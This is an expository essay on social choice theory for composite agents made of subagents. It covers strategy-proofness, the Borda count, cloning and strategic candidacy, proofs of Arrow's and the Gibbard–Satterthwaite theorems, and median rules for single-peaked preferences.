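The Borda count is strategy-proof if every subagent must report *x y z*, *y z x* or *z x y*. In the two rankings that put *x* above *y*, nothing lies between them, and in the one that puts *y* above *x*, *z* does. The order of *x* and *y* therefore determines how many options lie between them, so Arrow's independence and Maskin's version coincide, and the Borda count satisfies both. Vickrey's argument implies that it should then be strategy-proof. Maskin cites a proof by Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi that, for three options,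 this is essentially the only set of rankings on which the Borda count is strategy-proof.

### Judgements and whole rankings

Subagents sometimes report beliefs rather than preferences. Suppose the firm will launch its product only if the product is ready and there is a market for it.

| Department | Ready? | Market? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineering | No | Yes | No |
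| Finance | Yes | No | No |

If the firm takes a majority vote on each of the first two questions, both pass by two to one, and the firm launches. Finance can stop the launch by falsely reporting that the product is not ready. No department has changed its answer about the launch, but the firm's answer changes because it depends on the reports about readiness.

Dietrich and List (2007) proved in *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* that a rule for combining judgements is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. A rule is manipulable if a subagent that disagrees with the collective answer to some question can change that answer to its own by misreporting. Independence means that the collective answer to each question depends only on the reported answers to that question. Monotonicity means that an extra yes never turns a collective yes into a no.

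Vickrey's reasoning shows why the two conditions are enough. Independence is also necessary. If it fails, two profiles can have the same reported answers to a question but different collective answers. Suppose one profile is turned into the other by replacing one subagent's report at a time. At some step the collective answer flips, although the subagent whose report changed gave the same answer to that question in both reports. Either before or after the flip, that subagent disagrees with the collective answer, and it could change the collective answer to match its own by submitting the other report.

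A subagent that has an opportunity to lie may have no motive to do so. Finance gains from lying if it cares about stopping the launch. But if it cares about the firm holding correct views on readiness, lying defeats its purpose, because the firm ends up believing something that finance thinks is false.

When a rule outputs a whole ranking and meets Vickrey's conditions, any pair that a lie changes in the collective ranking moves away from the liar's true preferences, so lying never helps. Under other rules, whether lying helps depends on how a subagent compares one ranking with another.

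The Kemeny–Young method, for example, chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with all the reports combined. Suppose three subagents have the true rankings A B C, B C A and C A B. These rankings tie with four disagreements each, and a fixed tie-break selects C A B. If the first subagent reports B A C instead, B C A wins outright with three disagreements. The first subagent truly prefers B to C, so it gains if only the top action matters. If it cares about how many pairs the collective ranking orders the same way as its true ranking, it gains nothing, because the number is one in both cases.

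On a stricter standard, a lie benefits the liar only if the new ranking agrees with the liar's true ranking on every pair where the old one did, and on at least one more. No lie meets this standard under the Kemeny–Young method with a fixed tie-break. Suppose the new ranking would agree with the true ranking on two extra pairs. The old and new rankings then differ on only those two pairs, so an honest report already has two fewer disagreements with the new ranking than with the old, and no other report could widen that gap. If the old ranking won anyway, a lie could not have replaced it with the new one.

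The right standard depends on what the ranking is for. Maskin notes that Arrow saw it as a contingency plan, where the second option is a fallback if the first proves infeasible. A subagent that expects the first option to go ahead has little reason to care about the rest of the order, so it has the most to gain from a lie that changes only the top option.

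## Proposing extra actions to change which one wins

A subagent can also change the decision by adding to the list of actions, even if everyone ranks that list truthfully. Suppose five subagents choose between A and B by the Borda count. Three prefer B and two prefer A, so B wins by 3 points to 2. One of A's supporters then proposes C, a slightly worse version of A. The true rankings are now as follows.

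| Subagents | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | B | A | C |
| Two | A | C | B |

A gets 7 points, B gets 6 and C gets 2, so A wins. All five subagents prefer A to C. C affects the result only because A's supporters rank it between A and B, which increases A's lead over B in each of their reports from one point to two. B's supporters rank C last, so B's lead in their reports is still one point. This has the same effect as burying B, but A's supporters really do prefer C to B.

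Majority comparison chooses B with or without C, since B beats both A and C by three votes to two. The Borda count chooses A from A, B and C, but chooses B if C is removed. This violates contraction independence, the requirement that a winner still win when other actions are removed.

If the list contains *k* inferior copies of A, each of A's supporters gives A a lead of *k* + 1 points over B, so a single supporter of A could defeat 99 supporters of B by proposing 99 copies. B's supporters can also propose copies. In the example with five subagents, one inferior copy of B puts B back in front by 11 points to 9. A's supporters then need three copies of A in total to win again, and the exchange has no natural stopping point.

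In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011) prove that under the Borda count, copying can make any losing option win or tie for first, unless there is another option that every voter prefers to it. The proof assumes that the manipulator can choose how voters rank the copies relative to one another. Recruiting a near-copy of a politician is hard, but Elkind and colleagues point out that software agents voting on a joint plan can easily produce minor variations of it.

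### Vote splitting

Under plurality, adding an option usually hurts the one it resembles. Vote splitting occurs when *x* would beat *y* in a two-way contest but loses to *y* once *z* joins and takes some of *x*'s votes. In Dasgupta and Maskin's stylised Republican primary, Trump wins because Rubio and Kasich split the 60% of voters who rank him last. If either Rubio or Kasich left the race, the other would beat Trump.

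A manipulator under plurality should therefore propose variants of the rival's action rather than variants of its own. In the example with five subagents, A's supporters could propose two new versions of B. If each of B's three supporters preferred a different version, A would win with two votes, and each version of B would get one.

The economist Nicolaus Tideman did something similar at age twelve, in a story that Elkind and colleagues quote. He was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

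Whether this tactic works depends on how the rival's supporters split among the copies. Elkind and colleagues prove that if voters rank the copies at random, adding enough copies brings the chance of winning or tying arbitrarily close to 1 for any option that at least one voter ranks first. The chance never reaches 1 because all the voters might prefer the same copy, which would then keep all of the rival's first places.

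Other rules reward copying one's own option. Elkind and colleagues imagine an online poll in which each customer votes for two cameras. Sixty per cent rank Sony first, Nikon second and Kodak third, and the rest rank them in reverse. Nikon wins because everyone votes for it. If Sony enters a second, similar model, the 60% are likely to give both votes to Sony, and one of its cameras wins.

### Strategic candidacy

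A subagent can also gain by withdrawing an action. The firm described earlier follows sales when all three projects are available and finance when only two are. For any fixed list, this rule is strategy-proof, because one department decides alone. But with all three projects on the list, the firm launches the product, which finance likes least. If finance can withdraw its favourite project, saving the cash, the firm follows finance on the remaining two and repairs the software, which finance prefers to the launch.

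Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, studied whether a better voting rule could remove such opportunities. Their model has at least three potential candidates, and both voters and candidates have preferences about who wins. Each candidate decides whether to run, and the rule then chooses a winner from those who do. In a composite agent, the candidates are actions, and each has a sponsor who can propose or withdraw it.

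The rule may use only the voters' preferences among the candidates who are running. It must also satisfy unanimity, meaning that a running candidate wins if every voter ranks that candidate first among those running. The remaining condition is candidate stability, which *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice* (Ehlers and Weymark, 2001) defines to mean that no candidate would prefer the result of withdrawing when all the others run.

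Suppose candidates always rank themselves first and do not vote. By the theorem, any rule meeting these conditions then has a voter whose favourite wins whenever at most one potential candidate stays out. Ehlers and Weymark call this voter a dictator for large elections.

In a draft of the same paper, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998) show how an ordinary procedure fails. Three voters have the rankings *x y z*, *y z x* and *z x y*. They vote first on *x* against *y*, then on the winner against *z*. If they vote strategically, *y* wins, because the first voter sees that *x* would lose to *z* in the second round and so supports *y* in the first. But if *z* withdraws, *x* beats *y* by two votes to one. If candidate *z* prefers *x* to *y*, it gains by withdrawing.

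Ehlers and Weymark's proof connects the theorem to contraction independence. Suppose a losing candidate's withdrawal would change the winner. The rule ignores candidates' own preferences, so the loser might prefer the new winner, which would violate candidate stability. A stable rule must therefore keep the same winner when any one loser leaves the full list. This is contraction independence, applied only to the full list and the lists missing one candidate. Together with unanimity, it is enough for a version of Arrow's theorem to imply that there is a dictator.

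The result does not imply complete dictatorship. If a firm has ten possible projects, the dictator decides when nine or ten are on the list, but the firm could still use majority voting to choose between two. However, stability is a modest requirement too, since it concerns only withdrawals from the full list. Dutta and colleagues note that if running must be a dominant strategy for every candidate, the dictator decides on every list. Under any other unanimous rule, a candidate can sometimes gain by withdrawing, but the theorem does not establish how often.

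Members of a committee often vote on their own proposals. If they all rank their own proposals first, they never agree unanimously, so Dutta and colleagues use a stronger condition that ignores each candidate's preference for itself. If a loser's withdrawal may never change the winner, large elections must again have a dictator, who cannot be a candidate. If every voter is also a candidate, no rule meets these conditions. More rules meet the weaker requirement that no candidate gain by withdrawing. Dutta and colleagues describe one for three candidates and one outside voter. The outsider chooses the winner when two candidates run. When all three run, the outsider sets the order of the pairwise votes, in which only the candidates vote.

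Strategic entry can elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below one who stayed out. Another of their examples has three voters with the rankings *y z w x*, *z w x y* and *x y z w*. The voters are strategic, and they compare *y* with *w*, then the winner with *x*, then that winner with *z*. If all four candidates run, *y* wins. If *z* stays out, *w* wins. So if *z* prefers *w* to *y*, it will stay out and *w* will win, even though all three voters prefer *z* to *w*.

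### Why it matters when the list is fixed

The theorem on strategic candidacy requires a rule to ignore voters' opinions of candidates who are not running. Suppose instead that voters rank all the potential candidates in advance, Borda scores are computed from these full rankings, and the running candidate with the highest score wins. This rule satisfies contraction independence, so a loser's withdrawal does not change the winner, yet no voter is a dictator.

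*Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation* (Vannucci, 2022) treats this difference in timing as central. In its parallel procedure, subagents propose what should be on the list and, at the same time, rank every admissible action. The aggregator computes one collective ranking of all the admissible actions and uses the part that covers the list. Proposals cannot affect the order of that ranking, so every ranking rule is safe from agenda manipulation, whether or not it satisfies Arrow's independence.

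In his sequential procedure, subagents first settle the list and then rank only the actions on it. The aggregator therefore receives only each subagent's ranking of A against B when the list is A and B, and also receives C's place in each ranking if C is added. If adding C must never reverse the collective order of A and B, wherever the subagents rank C, that order can depend only on their reports about A and B, which is Arrow's independence condition.

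Vannucci's test is slightly looser, since it requires only that no subagent prefer one of the resulting collective rankings to the other. He proves that Arrow's independence is sufficient to pass it. He also states in a proposition that any rule passing the test must satisfy a weakened form of independence, but in the remark that follows he describes a rule that supposedly passes the test and violates that weakened form. These two claims cannot both be right. The simple argument about A, B and C does not depend on either of them, because it requires the collective order itself to stay the same.

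A firm could use the parallel procedure by fixing a master list of projects and collecting rankings of all of them before deciding which to consider, but somebody must still decide what goes on the master list. If C is on it in the Borda example, A leads B by 7 points to 6 whether or not C reaches the final list. A's supporters therefore have reason to propose C for the master list rather than the final list. Vannucci assumes that a separate procedure has already determined which actions are admissible, since otherwise the problem would repeat endlessly.

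Subagents must also rank actions that may never come up for a decision, which gives them more chances to rank a rival action falsely low. Vannucci identifies rules that also resist false rankings, if subagents prefer collective rankings that are closer to their own. These rules can treat all subagents equally and adopt any ranking that all of them report, but in some conflicts they rank two actions as tied even though every subagent prefers the same one of the two.

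### Rules that resist near-duplicates

Tideman's defence is to choose a rule that nobody can exploit by adding copies. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone changes neither whether one of the clones wins nor whether any other option wins. A and C are clones in the Borda example, so a rule with this property would have to choose B both with and without C.

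Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, illustrate the property with two clones, here called A1 and A2.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1 A2 B C |
| 2 | A2 A1 B C |
| 4 | B C A2 A1 |
| 3 | C A2 A1 B |

Under plurality, B wins with four first places. Without A2, A1 would have five and win. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, elects A1 with or without A2. If A2 is present, this rule removes it first, and its two votes pass to A1.

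Although this rule is independent of clones, a proposer can still affect which clone wins. If only A2, B and C are on the list, A2 wins. Adding A1 makes A1 the winner, although nine of the twelve voters prefer A2. Berker and colleagues therefore study a stronger property, composition consistency, which requires a rule to choose the best set of clones and then the best option within it. They find that the single transferable vote lacks this property but that it holds for a variant of Ranked Pairs, a method based on the sizes of head-to-head majorities.

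Independence of clones also doesn't protect against adding options that aren't clones. Rubio and Kasich are clones in the stylised primary, because every voter ranks them next to each other, but Trump is not a clone of either. With three candidates, the single transferable vote works like a runoff between the top two, so Trump's presence still decides which of the other two wins. The definition of clones is also strict, because two near-duplicates don't count as clones if even one voter ranks another option between them.

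Within these limits, clone independence removes the incentive to withdraw. Berker and colleagues prove that running is a dominant strategy under a clone-independent rule if the candidates' preferences about one another follow the clone structure. This is consistent with the theorem on strategic candidacy, because that theorem allows a candidate to have any preferences about which of its rivals wins.

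But participants may not trust the protection. Berker and colleagues observe that major American parties still hold primaries to choose one nominee even in the few elections that use the single transferable vote, where running several candidates would not reduce the party's chance of winning. They suggest that candidates and voters may struggle to see that the rule is safe. They also note that near-duplicates are especially easy to make when people vote on drafts of a text or rank language models, since someone can fine-tune a model slightly differently and enter it again.

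### Limits on who may propose

A simpler defence is to limit the number of proposals, for example by letting each subagent add only one. In the Borda example, A's two supporters could then add two inferior copies of A, but B's three supporters could restore B's victory by adding two or three copies of B. B's supporters would have to notice the threat, though, and the list would fill up with actions nobody wants. Under plurality, even one extra proposal may be enough to split the vote.

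The chief executive could instead reject any new action that every subagent ranks below one already on the list. This would exclude C, since all five subagents prefer A to C. But one of A's supporters could get C admitted by falsely ranking it first. If that false ranking also counted in the final decision, A would lose a point and tie with B at 6. If subagents could report again after C was admitted, A would win as before.

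A party primary is another way to limit proposals, but it works only if the losers stay out of the general election. Berker and colleagues describe the 1934 election for governor of Oregon, in which Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923.

Limits on proposals also cannot stop a subagent from withholding a good action. Dutta and colleagues cite earlier work by Dutta and Pattanaik showing that sponsors sometimes do better by not proposing their favourite. A chief executive can refuse a fourth version of the product launch, but if engineering keeps quiet about a cheaper repair it has thought of, she may never know.

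## Why full independence leaves only a dictator

Pairwise majority meets Vickrey's three conditions, but a Condorcet cycle leaves it without a top action. Naming a default action for such cases once again lets subagents gain by misreporting, and the theorems of Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite show that no other repair avoids this problem.

### Repairing majority rule

Suppose a composite agent chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and otherwise falls back on A. Three subagents have these true rankings.

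| Subagent | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. There is no Condorcet winner, so the agent does A, which subagent 2 likes least. If subagent 2 instead reports the ranking C B A, C beats both A and B and wins. Subagent 2 prefers C to A, so it benefits from misreporting.

Subagent 2 moved only B, and the decision changed from A to C even though no subagent changed its reported order of A and C. Independence had prevented a subagent from changing the decision this way, but the default allows it again, because whether the default applies depends on all three comparisons at once.

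A different default would not help. Each action comes last in one of the three rankings. Whichever action the rule picks, the subagent that ranks it last can report its middle option first, which makes that option the Condorcet winner. So with three subagents and three actions, no rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one can be strategy-proof, however it settles cycles.

The default also gives subagents a reason to create cycles. Suppose the true rankings are A B C, C B A and B A C. B beats both other actions and wins. If the first subagent ranks B last by reporting A C B, majorities prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, so the rule chooses the default, A, which is the first subagent's favourite.

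### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem shows that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, states it for a finite number of subagents and actions, with these assumptions:

- There are at least three actions.
- The rule accepts every possible profile of rankings.
- It turns each profile into a single collective ranking, which may contain ties.
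- If every subagent ranks *x* above *y*, so does the collective ranking (the Pareto condition).
- The collective order of *x* and *y* depends only on how each report orders *x* and *y* (Arrow's independence).

Any ranking rule that satisfies all of these conditions is dictatorial, meaning that whenever one particular subagent ranks any *x* above any *y*, the collective ranking does too, whatever the others report.

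Every non-dictatorial rule therefore breaks at least one assumption. Pairwise majority fails to produce a ranking when there is a cycle. The Borda count violates independence. The chief executive who reversed the sales department's ranking violated the Pareto condition, since she would put saving above launching even if all three departments preferred to launch. Vickrey's non-perversity is not on the list because the other conditions already force a dictatorship, and a dictatorship is never perverse.

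### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that produce a complete ranking, but a composite agent usually needs only an action. If the impossibility depends on requiring a ranking, a rule that only chooses an action might be both strategy-proof and responsive to several subagents.

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that no such voting rule exists. Gibbard proved it in 1973 for all significant voting systems that don't use chance. Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently in his doctoral thesis. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, he could not publish the thesis version because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's article, so in 1975 he published a version that tied the result to Arrow's theorem.

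The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns choice rules with the following properties:

- At least three actions can win, each under some profile.
- Subagents may report any ranking.
- The rule always chooses exactly one action, without using chance.
- The rule is strategy-proof.

Every such rule is dictatorial. One fixed subagent always gets its favourite among the actions that can win.

Whether the result applies depends on how many of the listed actions can win. It doesn't apply to a firm that lists ten projects but only ever chooses between two of them. *The Geometry of Manipulation* notes that dictatorships and two-outcome rules are exceptions, provided that they never count support for an option against it.

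The theorem still holds when the rule only has to handle profiles in which the subagents disagree about every pair of actions. *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain* (Campbell and Kelly, 2015) shows that a strategy-proof rule on these profiles is dictatorial if it has at least three possible outcomes. The proof starts from three subagents and three actions and extends to larger numbers. A designer therefore can't avoid a dictator by restricting the rule to cases of thorough disagreement, which are the cases where a composite agent most needs a rule.

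### From strategy-proofness back to independence

Vickrey argued from independence to strategy-proofness. One can also argue in the other direction, by turning a strategy-proof choice rule into a ranking rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions. Arrow's theorem then implies that there is a dictator. Reny notes that Gibbard's original proof also relied on Arrow's theorem. For simplicity, suppose every action on the list can win.

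The argument begins with monotonicity, which means that a chosen action stays chosen if no report moves it below an action it used to beat in that report. Suppose *x* is chosen, and then one subagent's report changes from *r* to *s*, where *x* still beats everything it beat in *r*. Reny shows that a strategy-proof rule cannot then switch from *x* to another action *y*.

1. A subagent whose true ranking is *r* gets *x* by being honest and could get *y* by reporting *s*. Since this lie must not pay, *r* ranks *x* above *y*.
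2. *x* still beats everything it used to beat, so *s* also ranks *x* above *y*.
3. A subagent whose true ranking is *s* gets *y* by being honest but could get *x* by reporting *r*. It prefers *x*, so it gains by lying, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

If several reports change, the same argument applies to them one at a time. Majority rule with a default fails this test. Subagent 2 ranked A last both before and after its lie, so A did not fall below any other option, but the lie still made A lose.

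Monotonicity also ensures that an action *x* wins if every report ranks it first. Some profile makes *x* win, and *x* keeps winning if we move it to the top of every report and rearrange the actions below it. Therefore, *y* cannot win if every report ranks *x* above *y*. If *y* did win, moving *x* to the top of every report would not put *y* below any new action, so *y* would still win. But every report would then rank *x* first, so *x* would have to win, which is a contradiction.

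Next, we build a collective ranking from a rule that produces only a choice. To compare *x* with *y*, we move both to the top two places in every report, keeping their order relative to each other. The rule must then choose one of them, and we rank that one collectively higher. Repeating this for every pair gives a full set of comparisons, which meets Arrow's conditions.

1. **Independence.** If two profiles agree on *x* and *y* in every report, then after the lifting they differ only in the order of the lower actions. If *x* wins in one, monotonicity makes it win in the other.
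2. **Pareto condition.** If every report ranks *x* above *y*, lifting the pair puts *x* first everywhere, so *x* wins.
3. **No cycles.** Suppose *x* is collectively better than *y*, *y* than *z*, and *z* than *x*. Lift all three to the top three places in every report. One of them must win. If it is *x*, drop *y* to third place everywhere. *x* has not fallen below anything, so it still wins. But *x* and *z* now fill the top two places, so *x* is collectively better than *z*, which contradicts the assumption. If *y* wins, dropping *z* gives the same kind of contradiction, and if *z* wins, dropping *x* does.

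The comparisons therefore form a ranking, and by Arrow's theorem one subagent dictates it. That subagent also dictates the choice. Suppose it ranks *x* first but the rule chooses *y*. By monotonicity, *y* would still win after lifting *x* and *y*, so the collective ranking would place *y* above *x*. That is impossible because the dictator ranks *x* above *y*.

The repaired majority rule shows what goes wrong without monotonicity. When the three true rankings form the cycle, lifting the pairs makes A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. When all three actions are contenders, A wins by default. If B then drops to the bottom of every report, C wins, even though A has not fallen below any other action.

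This construction also explains the one-to-one correspondence between strategy-proof choice rules and ranking rules that Satterthwaite (1974) established in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, the working paper behind his 1975 article. A strategy-proof choice rule always chooses the top action in the ranking built this way. But when subagents may hold any ranking over three or more actions, the correspondence pairs only dictatorships, with one pair for each subagent.

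That weakens Blin's case for independence as a protection against lying, because a designer who refuses to appoint a dictator cannot have a strategy-proof rule anyway. The remaining reason to respect independence where possible is that each departure from it can let a subagent gain by lying, as the Borda count and the default both do. A designer can reasonably weigh that reason against other aims.

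### One proof for both theorems

Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite showed in 1977 that monotonicity is equivalent to strategy-proofness when subagents may report any ranking. The argument above shows that strategy-proofness implies monotonicity. For the converse, suppose a subagent gains by lying under a monotonic rule. Its true ranking yields *x*, its false ranking yields *y*, and it truly prefers *y*. Suppose it instead reports *y* first and *x* second. Compared with the false report, *y* has not fallen below anything, so *y* must win. Compared with the true report, *x* has not fallen below anything, since *y* was already above it, so *x* must also win. They cannot both win, so no such lie exists.

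The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem follows. With at least three actions, a monotonic rule that chooses any action everybody ranks first must be dictatorial. Monotonicity does not mention lying, but it is a stronger requirement than it may sound. It is much stronger than requiring that extra support never hurt an action, because it also covers changes in the order of the other actions. The earlier Borda example violates it. A won when subagent 1 reported A C D B, but A loses to B if that report changes to A B C D, even though A is still in first place.

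Reny proves this theorem and Arrow's in parallel columns, with the same steps in each. In the column for choice rules, he finds the dictator by looking for the subagent whose report changes the decision.

1. Start with a profile in which everybody ranks *a* first and *b* last, so *a* wins. Raise *b* one place at a time in the first subagent's report, then in the second's, and so on. Once *b* is first in every report, *b* must win. So there is some subagent, *n*, at which raising *b* above *a* changes the winner from *a* to *b*.
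2. Go back to the profile just before that change. Move *a* to last place for every subagent before *n*, and to second last, just above *b*, for every subagent after *n*. Monotonicity, applied to the profiles on either side of the change, implies that *a* still wins.
3. Rearrange the other actions so that a third action, *c*, is above *b* in every report. This stops *b* from winning. The subagents after *n* can now rank *a* below *b* as well, and *a* wins even though everybody except *n* ranks it last.
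4. Any profile in which *n* ranks *a* first can be reached from this one without moving *a* below anything it beats. So *a* wins whenever *n* ranks it first.
5. The same reasoning applies to every other action. Two subagents cannot each have this power over different actions, because both actions would have to win when each subagent ranked its own first. One subagent must have the power over all of them.

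Step 3 of the proof needs a third action to keep *b* from winning. With only two actions, majority voting is strategy-proof and has no dictator.

In the column for ranking rules, independence replaces monotonicity, and the proof tracks the action at the top of the collective ranking instead of the chosen action. Reny adds that strategy-proofness could replace monotonicity at every step, which gives a direct proof of a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. He concludes that this theorem and Arrow's have identical logical foundations, although Arrow's assumes nothing about anyone's motives.

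*A Theorem on Preference Aggregation* (Barberà, 2003) derives Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from a single result, which also yields Amartya Sen's proof that the Pareto condition can conflict with individual liberty. *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root of Arrow's and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems* (Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò) traces both to one principle that applies to rankings and choices alike. The mathematics is not in serious doubt, so anyone who hopes to avoid the conclusion has to question the assumptions. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) formalised two proofs of Arrow's theorem in a logic that a computer can check and derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from them, though he found gaps in the published literature.

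### Ballots other than rankings

Gibbard proved his voting result from a wider theorem that also applies when subagents don't report rankings but instead give grades, approve several actions, bargain or take turns striking options off a list. The theorem concerns game forms, which are procedures that turn participants' actions into an outcome, without specifying what the participants want. A voting rule is a game form in which each participant's action is to state its preferences. As Miller (2007) summarises the theorem in *Power in Game Forms*, every "straightforward" game form with three or more outcomes is dictatorial. A game form is straightforward if every participant has a dominant strategy whatever its preferences are, and dictatorial if one participant can bring about any possible outcome on its own.

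Approval voting shows why the theorem is about dominant strategies rather than lies. Suppose each subagent can approve any number of actions, the action with the most approvals wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. If a subagent truly prefers A to B and B to C, its best ballot depends on how many approvals the others give each action.

| Approvals from the others | If it approves only A | If it approves A and B |
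|---|---|---|
| A 1, B 2, C 0 | A wins | B wins |
| A 0, B 1, C 2 | C wins | B wins |

Both ballots are consistent with the subagent's ranking, which puts A above B and B above C. But approving only A is better in the first case, approving both A and B is better in the second, and no other ballot is best in both. So the subagent has to guess how the others will vote, even if it never misstates its ranking.

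The revelation principle connects this theorem with the one about rankings. It converts any procedure in which every subagent has a dominant strategy, whatever its preferences, into a strategy-proof choice rule with the same possible outcomes. If there are three or more possible outcomes, that rule must have a dictator.

The theorem also limits one of Ngo's proposals, which is to give each subagent sole control over a type of decision. Suppose finance alone decides whether to hire new engineers, and engineering alone decides whether to repair the old software. The two decisions have four possible outcomes, and neither department can bring about all four by itself. So for some preferences, at least one department has no dominant strategy. Engineering might want to start the repair only if it gets the new staff, so it has to guess what finance will do. The arrangement works well if each department's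 preference about its own decision does not depend on the other's decision, but that restricts what the departments may want.

### What a composite agent has to accept

If a composite agent does not use a lottery and its subagents may have any preferences over the possible outcomes, it has to accept a dictator, a limit of two possible outcomes, or situations where a subagent gains by lying. The firm could let finance decide everything, and then no department would have a reason to lie. It could hold a majority vote between launching and repairing, but then it could never save the cash, even if all three departments wanted to. Or it could keep all three projects and share power among the departments, but then some department would sometimes gain by misreporting.

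The other ways to avoid this result are to restrict the preferences that subagents may have or to use chance in making the decision. Moreno and Walker point out that the original theorem does not rule out the first. It allows participants to claim any preference, so a rule might do better where the options have a natural structure, such as an order from smallest to largest, that limits which preferences make sense.

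For most composite agents, tolerating some lies is more attractive than appointing a dictator. The theorem guarantees only that some subagent can gain by lying in at least one profile. With three subagents and three actions, there are 216 possible profiles. Under majority rule with A as the default, a subagent can gain by lying in 24 of them. In 12 of those, the true rankings form a cycle, and in the other 12, a subagent whose favourite is A can create one. In the remaining 192 profiles, no subagent can gain by lying if the others are honest.

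These figures show that a rule can fail to be strategy-proof and still make honesty the best policy in most cases, though they do not measure the risk in a real firm, where departments do not draw their preferences at random. However, Friedgut, Keller and colleagues prove that, for three options, random lies succeed with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two outcomes.

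The theorem also does not imply that subagents know enough about one another's reports to find their profitable lies. A successful lie does not always harm the group, as the Roman senate's vote for banishment showed. Under majority rule with a default, subagent 2's lie replaced A with C, which made two of the three subagents better off. But when a supporter of A created a false cycle, A replaced B, although two of the three preferred B.

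## Restricted preferences and random choice

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only if at least three outcomes are possible, subagents may hold any ranking, and the rule does not use chance. When one of these conditions fails, truthful reporting can be a dominant strategy for every subagent without a dictator or payments.

### Two actions

Majority voting between two actions is strategy-proof, as the vote between launching and repairing showed, but other rules are too. For example, the firm could save its cash unless all three departments voted to launch. No department would have a reason to vote against its own preference, but the rule favours saving. Kenneth May showed in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two options that treats voters and options equally and lets extra support break a tie. Dasgupta and Maskin find the two-option case of limited interest because plurality,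 runoff voting and the Borda count all agree with majority voting there.

If more than two actions are available, a rule that chooses between only two of them violates the Pareto condition when subagents may hold any preferences. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for situations that naturally limit the preferences, as Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2024) point out in *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*.

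### Ideal points on a line

Suppose five subagents are setting a budget, and their ideal amounts, in millions, are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. A subagent's preferences are single-peaked if it has one ideal amount and, on each side of that amount, prefers closer amounts to more distant ones. A subagent with single-peaked preferences whose ideal is 5 must prefer 6 to 7 and 4 to 3, but may rank 4 and 7 in either order.

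If each subagent reports its ideal point and the rule chooses the median, the budget is 5. The subagent at 9 would like more, but any report above 5 leaves the median at 5, and any report below 5 lowers it. The subagents at 2 and 3 would like less, but misreporting can only raise the median or leave it at 5. The subagent at 5 already has what it wants. Groups cannot gain by misreporting together either. For example, if the subagents at 8 and 9 both reported 100, the median would still be 5.

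The mean is much easier to move.

| Reports | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 (true) | 5 | 5.4 |
| 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 | 5 | 7.6 |
| 2, 3, 5, 8, 27 | 5 | 9 |

The last subagent can raise the mean from 5.4 to 7.6 by reporting 20, and can get exactly the budget it wants by reporting 27. Limiting reports to between 0 and 10 would reduce the gain but not remove it, since a report of 10 still raises the mean to 5.6.

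The median is also a Condorcet winner. The subagents at 2, 3 and 5 prefer 5 to any larger budget, and those at 5, 8 and 9 prefer it to any smaller one. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, reports that Duncan Black established this in 1948 for any odd number of voters. With an even number, there may be two middle points, and Black let one voter break the tie.

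The firm's three departments also have single-peaked preferences if we order the projects save, repair, launch, because no department ranks repair last. Repair is the median of their three favourites, so the median rule chooses it, as pairwise majority does.

Weymark proves that every strategy-proof and Pareto efficient rule for single-peaked preferences depends only on the ideal points, so asking for nothing else loses no information that such a rule would use.

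However, the form of the report does not guarantee honesty. Suppose the subagent at 9 prefers a budget of 3 to a budget of 5 because it thinks a half-funded project is worse than a tiny one. Its preferences are then no longer single-peaked. If it reports 9, the budget is 5, but if it reports 0, the median falls to 3, which it prefers.

### Moulin's family of medians

The ordinary median is one of many strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, described the whole family of such rules that use only the reported ideal points. If the rule must treat *n* subagents equally and be Pareto efficient, the designer picks *n* − 1 fixed points in advance, and the rule chooses the median of those points and the *n* reports. The fixed points don't depend on the reports, so they give the subagents no new reason to lie.

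With five subagents there are four fixed points. On a line from 0 to 10, they affect the budget as follows.

| Fixed points | Budget when the ideals are 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 5 | The ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | The lowest ideal always wins |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | The budget stays at 6 unless all want less or all want more |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | The budget reflects how many subagents are on each side |

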